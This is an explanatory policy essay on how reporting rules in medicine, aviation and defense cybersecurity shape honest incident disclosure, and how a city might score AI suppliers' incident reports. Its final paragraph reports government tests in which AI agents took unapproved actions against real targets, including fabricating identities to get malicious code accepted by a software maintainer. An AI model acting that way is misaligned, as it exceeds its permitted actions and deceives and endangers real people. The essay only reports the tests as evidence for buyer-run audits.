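Waters, Studdert and colleagues tested this in *Impact of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Resolution of Malpractice Claims* by comparing claims from before and after the data bank opened. They found that doctors and insurers became less likely to settle, especially when the payment would have been under $50,000. That fits the theory, since an entry affects the decision most when little money is at stake. The drop also seems to have reduced payments on questionable claims, so some of the lost settlements may have been ones that doctors should never have had to make. The data bank opened everywhere at once, so there were no unaffected states to compare, and other changes in malpractice law during those years could have contributed.

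This can leave patients with real but modest injuries worse off. A doctor who might have admitted the error and let the insurer pay $30,000 may now dispute the claim to protect their career.

### Staying off the record

A hospital can also settle without creating an entry for the doctor if the patient drops the doctor from the claim and the hospital pays in its own name. Critics call this the "corporate shield". Public Citizen's *‘Corporate Shield’ Loophole Violates Federal Law and Jeopardizes Patient Safety* (2014) describes the consumer advocacy group's petition asking the government to close the loophole. The group argued that the practice deprives hospitals and state licensing boards of information they need.

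Michigan's disclosure program generally settles claims in the hospital's name. Kachalia and colleagues say that data bank reports on its individual caregivers are therefore rare, although the hospital keeps a full claims history for each caregiver and reports it when required. They warn that doctors may be less willing to settle at hospitals that don't settle in their own name. The best-known evidence that hospitals can afford to disclose errors therefore comes from one where doctors could usually admit an error without getting a permanent entry in the national data bank. The Michigan figures don't show how the program would have fared if each settlement had been recorded under a doctor's name.

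A decent argument for settling in the hospital's name is that, as Benjamin and Gallagher point out, most harm comes from failures in teams and systems, not from one person's actions. If a pharmacy stores two similar bottles side by side and a nurse or doctor picks the wrong one, putting that person on a national record will mislead the next employer. But settling in the hospital's name is equally effective at keeping a surgeon who has injured five patients through carelessness off the record.

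Hospitals can also avoid reporting some disciplinary actions. A hospital must report a doctor whose privileges it restricts or removes for more than 30 days because of poor care or conduct, so it can suspend a doctor for exactly 30 days and report nothing. By December 2007, almost half of US hospitals had never reported a disciplinary action, according to Public Citizen's *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*. At the end of 1993, about 75% had never reported one.

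These percentages may include many small hospitals that had nothing to report. A hospital that imposes one long suspension every 20 years on average has about a 42% chance of imposing none in 17 years. Research by the National Practitioner Data Bank found that larger hospitals were more likely to report an action, and that rural hospitals were about 80% less likely to do so than metropolitan ones. Those differences could reflect the number of doctors on staff, a rural hospital's fear of losing its only surgeon, or both. It is much less plausible that a hospital with hundreds of doctors had nothing to report in 17 years.

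Weak enforcement makes avoidance easy. A hospital that doesn't report can lose some of its legal protection when it reviews doctors' work, but someone first has to discover the omission. Coronis Health (2023), a medical billing company, quotes a Gothamist investigation's conclusion that "practically speaking, no one is going to catch that". Hospital administrators now have to attest every two years that they have submitted all required reports. This makes it riskier to withhold a report knowingly, but it doesn't affect 30-day suspensions, which hospitals never had to report.

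### When an honest payment creates an entry

Disclosure programs encourage doctors to admit errors so that the hospital can compensate the patient. The payment can then go on the doctor's record in the national data bank, which gives doctors a reason not to admit errors. Massachusetts and Oregon passed laws to encourage early disclosure and settlement, and Oregon's law tried to remove this conflict.

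The Massachusetts law, passed in 2012, requires patients to send a notice and wait six months before suing, which gives the hospital time to investigate and make an offer. Under Oregon's 2013 law, a notice that something went wrong starts confidential talks. Federal law requires a data bank report only when a payment results from a written claim or demand for payment, so, according to Fierce Healthcare, Oregon declared that its notice was neither a claim nor a demand for payment.

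Public Citizen objected, and in May 2014 the US Department of Health and Human Services agreed, deciding that the notices in both states counted as written claims and that any payments that followed had to be reported. The department said the Oregon law "was explicitly designed to avoid medical malpractice reporting", according to Becker's Hospital Review. HealthLeaders reported that a doctor who had helped write the Massachusetts law thought the ruling jeopardized that work.

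The department doesn't require a payment to be reported if the patient never demands money in writing, and National Practitioner Data Bank guidance applies this exception even to state-sponsored settlement talks. A hospital that finds its own error, tells the patient at once and agrees on compensation in conversation can therefore keep the payment off the doctor's record, but not if it waits until the patient demands money in a letter. The rule rewards early disclosure, apparently by accident. It also gives hospitals a reason to discourage patients from writing anything down, and a patient who has never made a formal demand may settle for too little.

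The ruling doesn't seem to have ended either program. Oregon's was still running in 2023, according to the Oregon Patient Safety Commission (2023), which tells participants that the program doesn't change the federal reporting rules. The Massachusetts comparison included claims through 2017, three years after the ruling, and found no worsening in liability. But no published study appears to have tested whether the ruling made doctors less willing to admit errors.

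A city could create the same conflict by asking bidders to list every payment they have made to people their AI systems harmed. Suppose supplier A's system wrongly stops two families' benefits and A compensates both, while supplier B's system does the same to one family and B tells them to sue. A would have two payments to declare and B would have none. If the city instead asked how many people each system had harmed and how many of them the supplier had compensated, A's payments would count in its favor. But the city would have to get the number of people harmed from its own case files, because B has an incentive to report that it harmed nobody.

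## Immunity for pilots and air traffic controllers who report

Aviation regulators have promised not to punish pilots and air traffic controllers who report their own mistakes. They have often promised to keep their names secret as well, whereas a malpractice payment in the national data bank stays attached to the doctor's name. Some of the regulators' promises began or ended on a known date, so changes in the number of reports should show whether the promises affected reporting.

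### The first American promise

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has encouraged pilots since 1959 to report near midair collisions, in which two aircraft almost hit each other. According to FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), many incidents seemed to go unreported because people feared punishment for breaking a rule. From January 1968 the FAA provided a postage-free form and promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if the report revealed a violation. The promise was originally for one year, but FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it to the end of 1971.

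Eisenbraun writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) that reports "fell dramatically" once immunity ended, and that the FAA got so few that it abandoned the program. He gives no annual counts, and the table in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012) starts in 1980. He relied on testimony that aviation groups gave Congress in 1979, when they were defending a later promise of immunity. He also writes that the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, but the agency's circulars show that it lasted four years.

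Even if reports did collapse, the loss of immunity may not have been the only cause. The FAA canceled the reporting form on the day immunity ended (*Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1972), and pilots then had to report by radio, by telephone or through a local office. Without counts, nobody can separate the effect of losing immunity from that of losing the form.

Later counts of near collisions were unreliable because the FAA failed to record many reports. After it fired three-quarters of its air traffic controllers in 1981 for striking, it cited falling counts as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that were missing from the database. The FAA then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475, and for 1984 from 299 to 589. A city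 official who has to defend choosing an AI supplier could have a similar reason not to record reports.

### Why NASA receives the reports

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. According to the National Academies' *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same air traffic instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines.

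The FAA set up a new reporting program in 1975 and again offered to waive most penalties, but few people used it. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard attributes this to distrust of an agency that could punish people for the mistakes it asked them to report. In April 1976 the FAA therefore handed the program to NASA, which does aviation research but can't fine or suspend a pilot. Reynard directed the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System.

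Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, according to Eisenbraun. The FAA had offered a waiver both before and after the change, so trust in NASA probably explains much of the increase. Some of the increase may reflect publicity, because pilots' and controllers' organizations had mostly opposed the FAA's program but agreed to recommend NASA's to their members. The tenfold figure is only a rough guide because it comes from the 1979 testimony.

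Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, descends too low, and mails NASA a report with a detachable strip that carries the pilot's name. A lawyer checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it goes to the Justice Department or the accident investigators with the name attached. Otherwise, an analyst may phone the pilot for details. The analyst then returns the strip as proof of filing and deletes anything that could identify the people or companies involved. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

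The system gives reporters two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use the report as evidence against them, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the reporter meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
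- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

Reynard thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence. A buyer that promised only to waive the formal deduction for an incident would give suppliers the less important protection.

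The ten-day limit also gives people less reason to avoid looking for violations than a time limit that starts only at discovery. Under the later wording in NASA (2016), the ten days run from the violation or from when the person "became aware or should have been aware" of it. A supplier that ignored its own alerts could miss a deadline written this way, though a buyer would have to decide what the supplier should have noticed.

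### What happened when the FAA narrowed the waiver

The original waiver covered everyone involved in a reported incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. Eisenbraun reports Bond's figures for 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had to drop another 116 because of the waiver. Bond also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

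Losing about a quarter of its cases hurt the FAA, but the waiver did not cause all of those losses. Congressman John Burton found that in about 28% of the halted cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. Bond's opponents feared that people would stop reporting without the waiver. The two sides compromised on protecting only the person who files, and only if that person has no earlier violation. The FAA later counted only violations from the previous five years.

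Reporting grew after the waiver was narrowed. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s. Its total passed 297,000 by about 1995, according to Reynard, and 1.3 million by May 2017, according to NASA (2017), or roughly 45,000 a year between those dates. Air traffic also grew, so these totals can't show how many reports the change prevented. But they show that a reporting system can thrive without protecting everyone, at least when people trust the organization that receives the reports.

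### Denmark's law of 2001

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what pilots and others had reported. Christensen (2007), an official at the regulator, says in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. He mentions no new penalty or form that might explain the drop, so fear of exposure is the most likely cause. AI vendors have similar fears about public-records laws, and the Danish drop suggests that publicity alone can suppress many reports.

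Parliament then unanimously changed the law. From August 2001, the law required aviation staff to report specified events and barred the authorities from disclosing the reports. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people who report within 72 hours can't be prosecuted or disciplined for the event, unless it involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

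| Reports in Denmark | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports by air traffic controllers | 15 in the last year | 980 in the first year |
| Controllers' reports of aircraft getting too close together | 15 in the last year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Pilots' reports of problems in flight | No count given | Up by more than 75% |

The first two rows come from GAIN, an international aviation safety network. The third comes from Denmark's 2003 ICAO paper, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*.

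The jump from 15 to 980 reports makes the effect of immunity look much larger than it was. All 15 earlier reports concerned aircraft that got too close together, and reports of that kind only about tripled. Nearly all the rest of the 980 concerned events that controllers had not been reporting, such as equipment failures and small departures from procedure. Reporting many of these would have embarrassed nobody, so the new duty to report them explains the increase better than immunity does.

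Even the tripling in reports had several possible causes. Reporting became compulsory on the day immunity began. The air traffic control company, Naviair, also wrote to every controller, held many briefings, introduced electronic forms and set up a new department to investigate reports and tell controllers what it had found. Without an unaffected group of controllers for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase each change caused.

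The increase in pilots' reports may have mostly reversed an earlier drop caused by the forced release. If their reports had also halved by 1998 and stayed at that level until the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them back to about 88% of the 1996 level.

The increase lasted. Denmark received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and still averaged about 3,700 a year through early 2007. The reports also helped the regulator discover that private pilots were entering runways when they shouldn't. It traced the problem mainly to one airport with a complicated layout and ran a safety campaign in the fall of 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006.

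### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

A 2003 EU directive similarly called for compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting. Regulation 376/2014, which replaced the directive, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation staff to report certain kinds of events, and limits how far governments and employers can punish them for honest mistakes. It does not protect deliberate violations or gross negligence.

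This distinction is the core of what aviation calls "just culture". A controller who mishears an altitude should be able to report it without punishment, but one who works drunk should not. Many cases fall in between. GAIN notes that people often break rules to please their employer, and that some workplaces expect staff to break certain rules but punish them if an accident follows. Suppose an engineer at an AI supplier skips a test because the city wants an update by Friday. If managers have praised such shortcuts before, it would be unfair to call the engineer reckless, though the company might deserve the label.

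GAIN recommends that organizations agree in advance on who makes these judgments and separate the department that collects reports from the people who can impose discipline. Naviair gives only its investigators access to the reports. They can tell management who filed one only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the person's competence.

Under the Danish system, an employer can still retrain a controller or remove one from duty for safety reasons, but not as punishment. Similarly, if a benefits system keeps stopping payments, a city could suspend it without treating the suspension as a penalty. But the supplier would lose the same revenue either way, and would consider that loss when deciding whether to report.

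Legal protection doesn't guarantee good reporting. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, once blamed poor reporting on the lack of such protection in most European states, according to FlightGlobal. Yet Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025), who interviewed 13 airline captains in Europe long after the regulation took effect, concluded that just culture had not reached its full potential to encourage reports. Thirteen captains are too few to represent all of Europe, but their answers fit the Danish experience, in which the law came with briefings, feedback and easier forms.

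### Would this work for AI suppliers?

Aviation groups agreed to support NASA's system in 1976 only after the FAA removed references to individual airlines and aircraft models from the database. A buyer choosing between AI suppliers needs that kind of information. A city could learn from an AI version of the database that benefits agents sometimes skip a check, and could test every bidder's system for that fault, but it couldn't learn which supplier had reported it. If only three firms sold such systems, deleting the names might not hide the supplier.

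Pilots also have better reasons to report than suppliers do. Reporting a confusing instruction may save a pilot's own life, and a pilot who stays silent about a violation risks losing their license if someone else saw it. The managers of an AI supplier rarely depend on the benefits their system handles. They gain from fixing a fault in their own product, but warning competitors about it does little for them.

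Aviation can forgive near misses partly because crashes are hard to hide. Accidents fall outside the immunity rules, and investigators examine them whether or not anyone reports them. Harm from an AI system can go unnoticed, because a family whose payment it wrongly stops may assume that they no longer qualify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, points out that an agent's failure can unfold over many steps. EU law requires companies to keep logs for six months, which may run out before anyone notices a gradual attack. An AI supplier could therefore report its near misses to gain protection and leave out the harmful incidents, with less risk of being caught than an airline.

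The airlines' own programs may be a better model for reporting inside an AI company. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes programs in which pilots report mistakes to their own airline and the FAA gives them limited immunity. An AI supplier could likewise promise not to cut the bonuses of engineers who log incidents. That would help the supplier find its faults but wouldn't give it a reason to tell a buyer about them.

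Denmark's rule for incidents with two witnesses may transfer better. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. When an AI supplier builds on another company's model, both companies may see signs of the same fault. A buyer could reduce the penalty only for a company that reports the fault itself. Staying silent would then be riskier, because the other company might report. But each might also use its report to blame the other. Traficom's *Reporting culture*, guidance from Finland's transport regulator, warns that when organizations start reporting, people tend to report other parties' failures before their own.

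## Cyber incident reports by defense contractors

The US Defense Department requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Its officials may not treat a report by itself as proof of poor security. These rules are a closer model for AI buyers than aviation's, because the department both receives the reports and awards the contracts. GSA's AI clause apparently has no similar protection.

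### What contractors must report and who reads it

The reporting duty is in DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the department's supplement to federal purchasing rules. The promise about how officials interpret reports was in section 204.7302 until February 2026, when an overhaul of the rules moved it to section 240.370-3(d) but left the clause's number unchanged. The move brought only minor changes, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*. The current wording is in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July order that tells contracting officers to use the revised text.

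The clause applies to contractors that keep sensitive but unclassified military information, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers, or that provide support critical to military operations. It doesn't apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. An incident counts even if its effect on a system is only "potentially adverse", so contractors must report some near misses.

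Suppose a company that makes aircraft parts finds an intruder's software on a server. The company must report the incident through a government website within 72 hours of discovery. It must also check what else the intruder reached, send the malicious software to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The department can ask for those copies and for access to the company's equipment. The Cyber Crime Center emails the report to the officers who manage the contracts listed in it.

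The rules limit who else can read the details. Outside firms that help the government analyze a report must keep it confidential, and the company that filed it can sue them if they don't. A subcontractor reports directly to the department and only has to give the company that hired it a report number. An AI developer whose model is part of another firm's product might prefer a similar arrangement over giving that firm a full account of an incident.

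Contractors at other agencies may soon have the same 72-hour deadline. In October, Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* that government-wide rules with that deadline were almost complete.

### What "by itself" leaves open

Under the defense rules, a reported incident "must not, by itself, be interpreted as evidence" that the contractor had inadequate security or violated the clause. Before assessing the contractor's compliance, a contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff. The officer must also consider the incident as part of an overall assessment.

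A report can't prove a violation, but it can still prompt a search for one, as a doctor's protected apology can. If the officials who need the contractor's work request an assessment, the contracting officer asks the contractor how it put the required security controls in place, to find out whether any were missing or inadequate when the incident happened.

If the assessment finds a missing control, the contractor may have broken the clause, and the department can use ordinary contract remedies, including termination. The protective sentence doesn't mention past-performance ratings or future awards. An officer shouldn't infer poor security from the report alone, but could still give the contractor a lower rating for a slow or confused response.

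The department can also share what it learns with law enforcement and use the report for any lawful government purpose. That matters most to contractors that have exaggerated their security, because a false statement about it can violate the False Claims Act. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. The company had given itself a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The case was brought by a whistleblower and not prompted by an incident report, but an inspection after a report could uncover the same kind of false score.

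The protection is therefore worth more to contractors that have been honest about their security. Suppose reporting an incident costs an honest contractor $200,000, mostly in staff time, and getting caught concealing it costs $3 million. Reporting is cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is above about 7%. A contractor with a false score also has to worry about the assessment. If the assessment has a 50% chance of exposing the score, at a cost of $4.6 million, reporting costs $2.5 million on average. Getting caught concealing the incident would probably lead to the same assessment, bringing that cost to $5.3 million on average. Reporting would then be cheaper only if the chance of getting caught were above 47%.

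The department probably most needs to hear from contractors with weak security, but it can't reasonably promise to ignore fraud to get their reports. It can reward contractors that correct a false statement before anyone else finds it. In 2023 a Verizon unit told the government that one of its internet services hadn't fully met security requirements. The unit paid about $4.1 million, and the Justice Department gave it credit for disclosing the problem and cooperating. The two settlements were similar in size, but they involved different contracts and violations, so the similarity doesn't show that the credit was small.

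The scores contractors give themselves now matter more because in July 2026 the department suspended the next phase of a program that would have required more contractors to get certified by outside assessors. Government staff can still assess contractors themselves.

### Late and incomplete reports

GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) examined how well contractors had complied. The department received more than 1,500 mandatory reports between September 2015 and the end of 2021, roughly 240 a year. Contractors also sent 4,371 voluntary reports about activity that didn't meet the mandatory threshold. They were willing to report more than required, though a few companies could account for most of the voluntary reports.

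GAO used a random sample to estimate how often the mandatory reports were late or incomplete, with a margin of error of up to eight percentage points.

| Problem with the report | Estimated share of mandatory reports |
|---|---|
| Filed more than 4 days after discovery | 51% |
| Filed more than 20 days after discovery | 20% |
| Contractor didn't know whether the attack had succeeded | 55% |
| Contractor didn't know whether the attack had affected sensitive defense information | 21% |
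| No clear answer on which military programs or systems were involved | 20% |

Some contractors start counting the 72 hours only after an internal review has confirmed the incident, which can delay a report by several weeks. Officials at the Cyber Crime Center blamed unclear definitions of "incident" and "discovery". They also told GAO that several contractors had found malicious software from SolarWinds, a Russian intelligence operation, on their systems but hadn't reported it because they hadn't seen it run or take data. The definition of "incident" covers potential harm, so these contractors probably read it too narrowly. AI suppliers could similarly fail to report an agent that gains access to a file but doesn't appear to open it.

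The missing details are easier to excuse, because contractors often know little after three days. The officials said complete information was generally more important than speed. But only about 11% of reports had a follow-up, and contractors sometimes didn't respond to questions. The Cyber Crime Center also couldn't enforce the deadline, because enforcement was each contracting officer's job.

Poor reports probably have causes besides fear of losing contracts. The department's own cybersecurity units, which don't compete for its contracts, left the discovery date out of 91% of their incident reports. A poorly designed database caused some of those omissions.

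GAO's figures don't show what share of incidents contractors reported. The department's cybersecurity units monitored contractors' connections to its network and recorded incidents there, but they didn't share those records with the Cyber Crime Center. Comparing the records with contractors' reports could have helped estimate the share reported, at least for incidents on those connections.

The figures also can't show whether the protective wording led contractors to report more. GAO studied whether reports were complete and timely, not what persuades companies to file them. The wording was already in the rules when the department broadened the reporting duty in 2015, so there is no period when contractors had the same duty without the protection to use as a comparison.

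Some companies conceal breaches. In a 2023 Bitdefender survey of about 400 IT and security professionals in the United States and five European countries, 42% said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew they should report it, and 30% said they had kept one confidential. Bitdefender sells security products, and the survey wasn't specifically about defense contractors, so it doesn't show how many incidents the department missed.

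### Stronger protection under the 2022 cyber incident law

Congress gave reports much broader protection in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The law will require companies in critical sectors, such as energy and healthcare, to report substantial incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

| | Defense clause | CIRCIA |
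|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The customer | CISA |
| Use against the company by officials | A report alone is not evidence of poor security | Regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they have only from the report |
| Use in private lawsuits | No specific ban | Courts can't admit the report as evidence |
| Public-records requests | The government must protect proprietary information | The report is exempt |

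CIRCIA also limits federal agencies to using a report for listed purposes, such as improving cybersecurity, preventing serious harm and prosecuting the attackers. Choosing contractors isn't one of them, so an agency shouldn't use a CIRCIA report to score a bid. If a contract also requires the company to report to its customer, that second report doesn't get the same protection.

Companies that don't report can lose some of these protections. If CISA believes a company has failed to report, it can ask for the information and then issue a subpoena. CISA can pass subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators, who can use it against the company. This gives companies a reason to report before CISA contacts them.

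Despite these protections, customers whose data was stolen in a breach can still sue and use the company's other records to prove their case. The ban on using evidence covers the report and documents created solely to prepare it, but not an engineer's earlier email warning about the weakness.

The reporting duty isn't yet in force. CISA was supposed to issue the final rule by fall 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). It also missed a later target of September, which was reported in Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House on October 1, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House, with deadlines set* (2026). The rule was still awaiting review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident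 Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), so it is too early to measure whether stronger protections produce more reports than the defense rule does.

### Why lawyers keep findings off paper

A company can meet a 72-hour reporting deadline and still avoid writing down why the breach happened. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes much of this avoidance to lawyers' fear of litigation. The study draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, according to GCN (2022).

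*Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (2022), an earlier article by the same researchers, explains that companies that suspect a breach increasingly call a lawyer first. The lawyer then coordinates the response, including the technical investigation. US law protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, as well as documents prepared for a lawsuit, so lawyers try to get the investigators' findings covered by one of these protections.

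Courts have often rejected these attempts. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes a 2021 case in which a company's lawyers commissioned a forensic report separate from the one its security adviser was preparing. The court still refused to protect the lawyers' report because the company had used it for business purposes. In another case that year, a court refused to protect a report because the company had hired the investigator before it knew whether a breach had occurred.

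After such rulings, lawyers further restricted what investigators could write and whom they could tell. Investigators now write no forensic report for many breaches, according to Mondaq's *Bonus Episode 435 How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, the notes to a podcast with the three researchers. This keeps damaging findings from people suing the company but also makes it harder for the company to learn from the breach, as Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports.

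This could be one reason defense contractors' reports contain so many unknowns. 55% of reports didn't give the outcome of the attack and only 11% had a follow-up, so at least 44% lacked both. Some contractors may never have learned the outcome, and others may have learned it but avoided putting it in writing. GAO's figures don't show how many contractors were in each group, and the interviews covered breaches in general rather than those at defense contractors.

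A shorter deadline wouldn't help, because a lawyer can approve a prompt notice that explains almost nothing. The defense clause's requirement to preserve copies of affected systems is a better remedy, since the department can examine them even if the contractor's investigator wrote nothing. A city could similarly require an AI supplier to keep an agent's logs after an incident and let the city inspect them.

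Schwarcz and his coauthors recommend broader confidentiality for companies' responses to breaches, combined with new duties to collect and share forensic evidence. Investigators could then write candidly, and regulators could still hold companies responsible for poor security. For an AI supplier, achieving both would depend on which records the law kept confidential. Protecting an engineer's analysis of why an agent stopped a family's payment might encourage the engineer to write it down, but the family would still need the agent's logs to challenge the decision.

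## Scoring rules that reward candor without hiding risk

A buyer can't control every consequence a supplier faces for reporting an incident, but it can choose what to score. Six scoring designs could make honest reporting less damaging to suppliers while still counting real danger against them. No published study appears to have tested any of these designs on AI suppliers, so the case for each relies on evidence from older fields and guesses about how suppliers would respond.

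### No deduction for a prompt report

Under the simplest design, the city deducts nothing for an incident that the supplier reports within, say, 15 days. A supplier caught hiding one loses its whole incident score or even the contract. A supplier that knows about an incident will then usually report it. Fear of lawsuits seems to hold back reports in medicine. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if lawyers couldn't obtain them for lawsuits.

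A supplier can get around this rule by not looking for incidents. It can also use a late report to escape a penalty. If it has known about a fault for a year and hears that auditors are coming, it can report the fault the day before they arrive and claim to have found it a week earlier.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of leading AI companies, describes conditions that would prevent some of this. Organizations get reduced penalties or immunity only if they find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. Some serious or bad-faith cases don't qualify. A city could similarly protect only suppliers whose monitoring it has inspected, so that a supplier that stopped looking for incidents would lose the protection.

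### Separate marks for danger and candor

The city could instead give one mark for how dangerous the system is and another for how openly the supplier reports. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit whose index compares AI companies on safety, already treats serious incident reporting as a separate indicator. With two marks, an evaluator can record both that a system failed often and that its supplier was honest about it.

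The danger mark can't be based on the supplier's own reports, or each honest report would still lower it. Adding the two marks together would also let good reporting offset a poor danger mark. If each is worth five points, a supplier could lose three because its system wrongly stops many payments, then win them back with well-written reports.

The city could avoid this by rewarding candor with money instead of points. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that AI developers make upfront payments and get them back gradually if they participate in a reporting scheme in good faith. On a $10 million contract, the city could hold back 2% and release the $200,000 after a year of honest reporting. The supplier would gain from being candid without outscoring a safer rival.

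Suppliers would soon learn what a candid report looks like, though, and could pick harmless incidents with flattering endings to describe in great detail. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes "good faith" credits from regulators for firms that disclose near misses. If a buyer gave a credit for each near miss, suppliers would have a reason to report every minor problem.

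### Scoring the response and whether the fault came back

A fault that the supplier has fixed can't hurt the city's claimants, but one that keeps returning probably will. The city could therefore ignore the number of incidents and score how quickly the supplier stopped the harm, whether it found the cause and whether the fault recurred.

This design suits AI because one fault can produce many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many as an unsolved question. The answer matters less if the city scores repairs, because a supplier that has to notify five agencies about one faulty update has one repair to make.

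A supplier could find a fault in March, fix it in May and report it then as fixed within a day. It could also call a recurrence a new fault, or replace the model and claim that earlier faults no longer count. The city can check the reported dates against the supplier's logs. The city could also define recurrence by the harm, so that a second wrongly skipped check within six months counts as a recurrence whatever caused it.

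### Rates adjusted for use and detection

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, says that customers trust aviation because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. A city could similarly divide each supplier's incidents by the number of claims it handled, then correct for the share of its incidents that the supplier detects. This design is the fairest to a large supplier with good monitoring.

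Suppliers could inflate the number of tasks by counting one claim as ten. They could also exaggerate their detection rate. If supplier B, which reported three of its 30 incidents, said it detected 90% of them, the city would estimate that B had about three. The detection rate therefore has to come from someone other than the supplier.

The city could measure it by submitting 50 fictional claims it expects the system to get wrong and counting how many of the errors the supplier reports. Fictional claims may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test would probably overstate the share of real errors the supplier reports. Automated monitoring alone is likely to miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

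### A confidential channel to a third party

Suppliers could report to an independent body that shares only pooled findings with buyers, except when a hazard remains unfixed. Suppliers might tell such a body things they would never tell a customer. The city would learn that benefits agents sometimes skip a check, but not which supplier reported it.

An industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is developing something similar. It has more than 120 member organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the alliance's plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would confidentially collect reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organizations and publish guidance. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have four business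 days to report an incident to the exchange and 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure. OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance.

A supplier could use such a channel to look responsible while its customers hear nothing. It could report a serious hazard and then keep saying the repair is nearly finished, so the body would need to set a deadline for telling buyers. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay by a pilot and former UN official, argues that reports should stay confidential but lessons should be public by default, and that the company involved shouldn't alone decide what is safe to publish. It also points out that SAFE has no neutral public body like NASA and would admit governments only as observers.

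Companies may decide not to join. US railroads have a confidential reporting scheme modeled on aviation's and also run by NASA. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part, and that some left because they thought it ineffective.

### Audits and tests instead of self-reports

The city could score suppliers on its own tests and inspections instead of their reports, as the Rome utility Acea did with its contractors. A supplier then couldn't improve its score by staying silent.

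Tests can reveal behavior that no supplier has reported. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe 122 runs in July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In ten runs, the agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions, some of them against real targets. For example, they created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. A city that runs its own tests should therefore keep them away from live systems.

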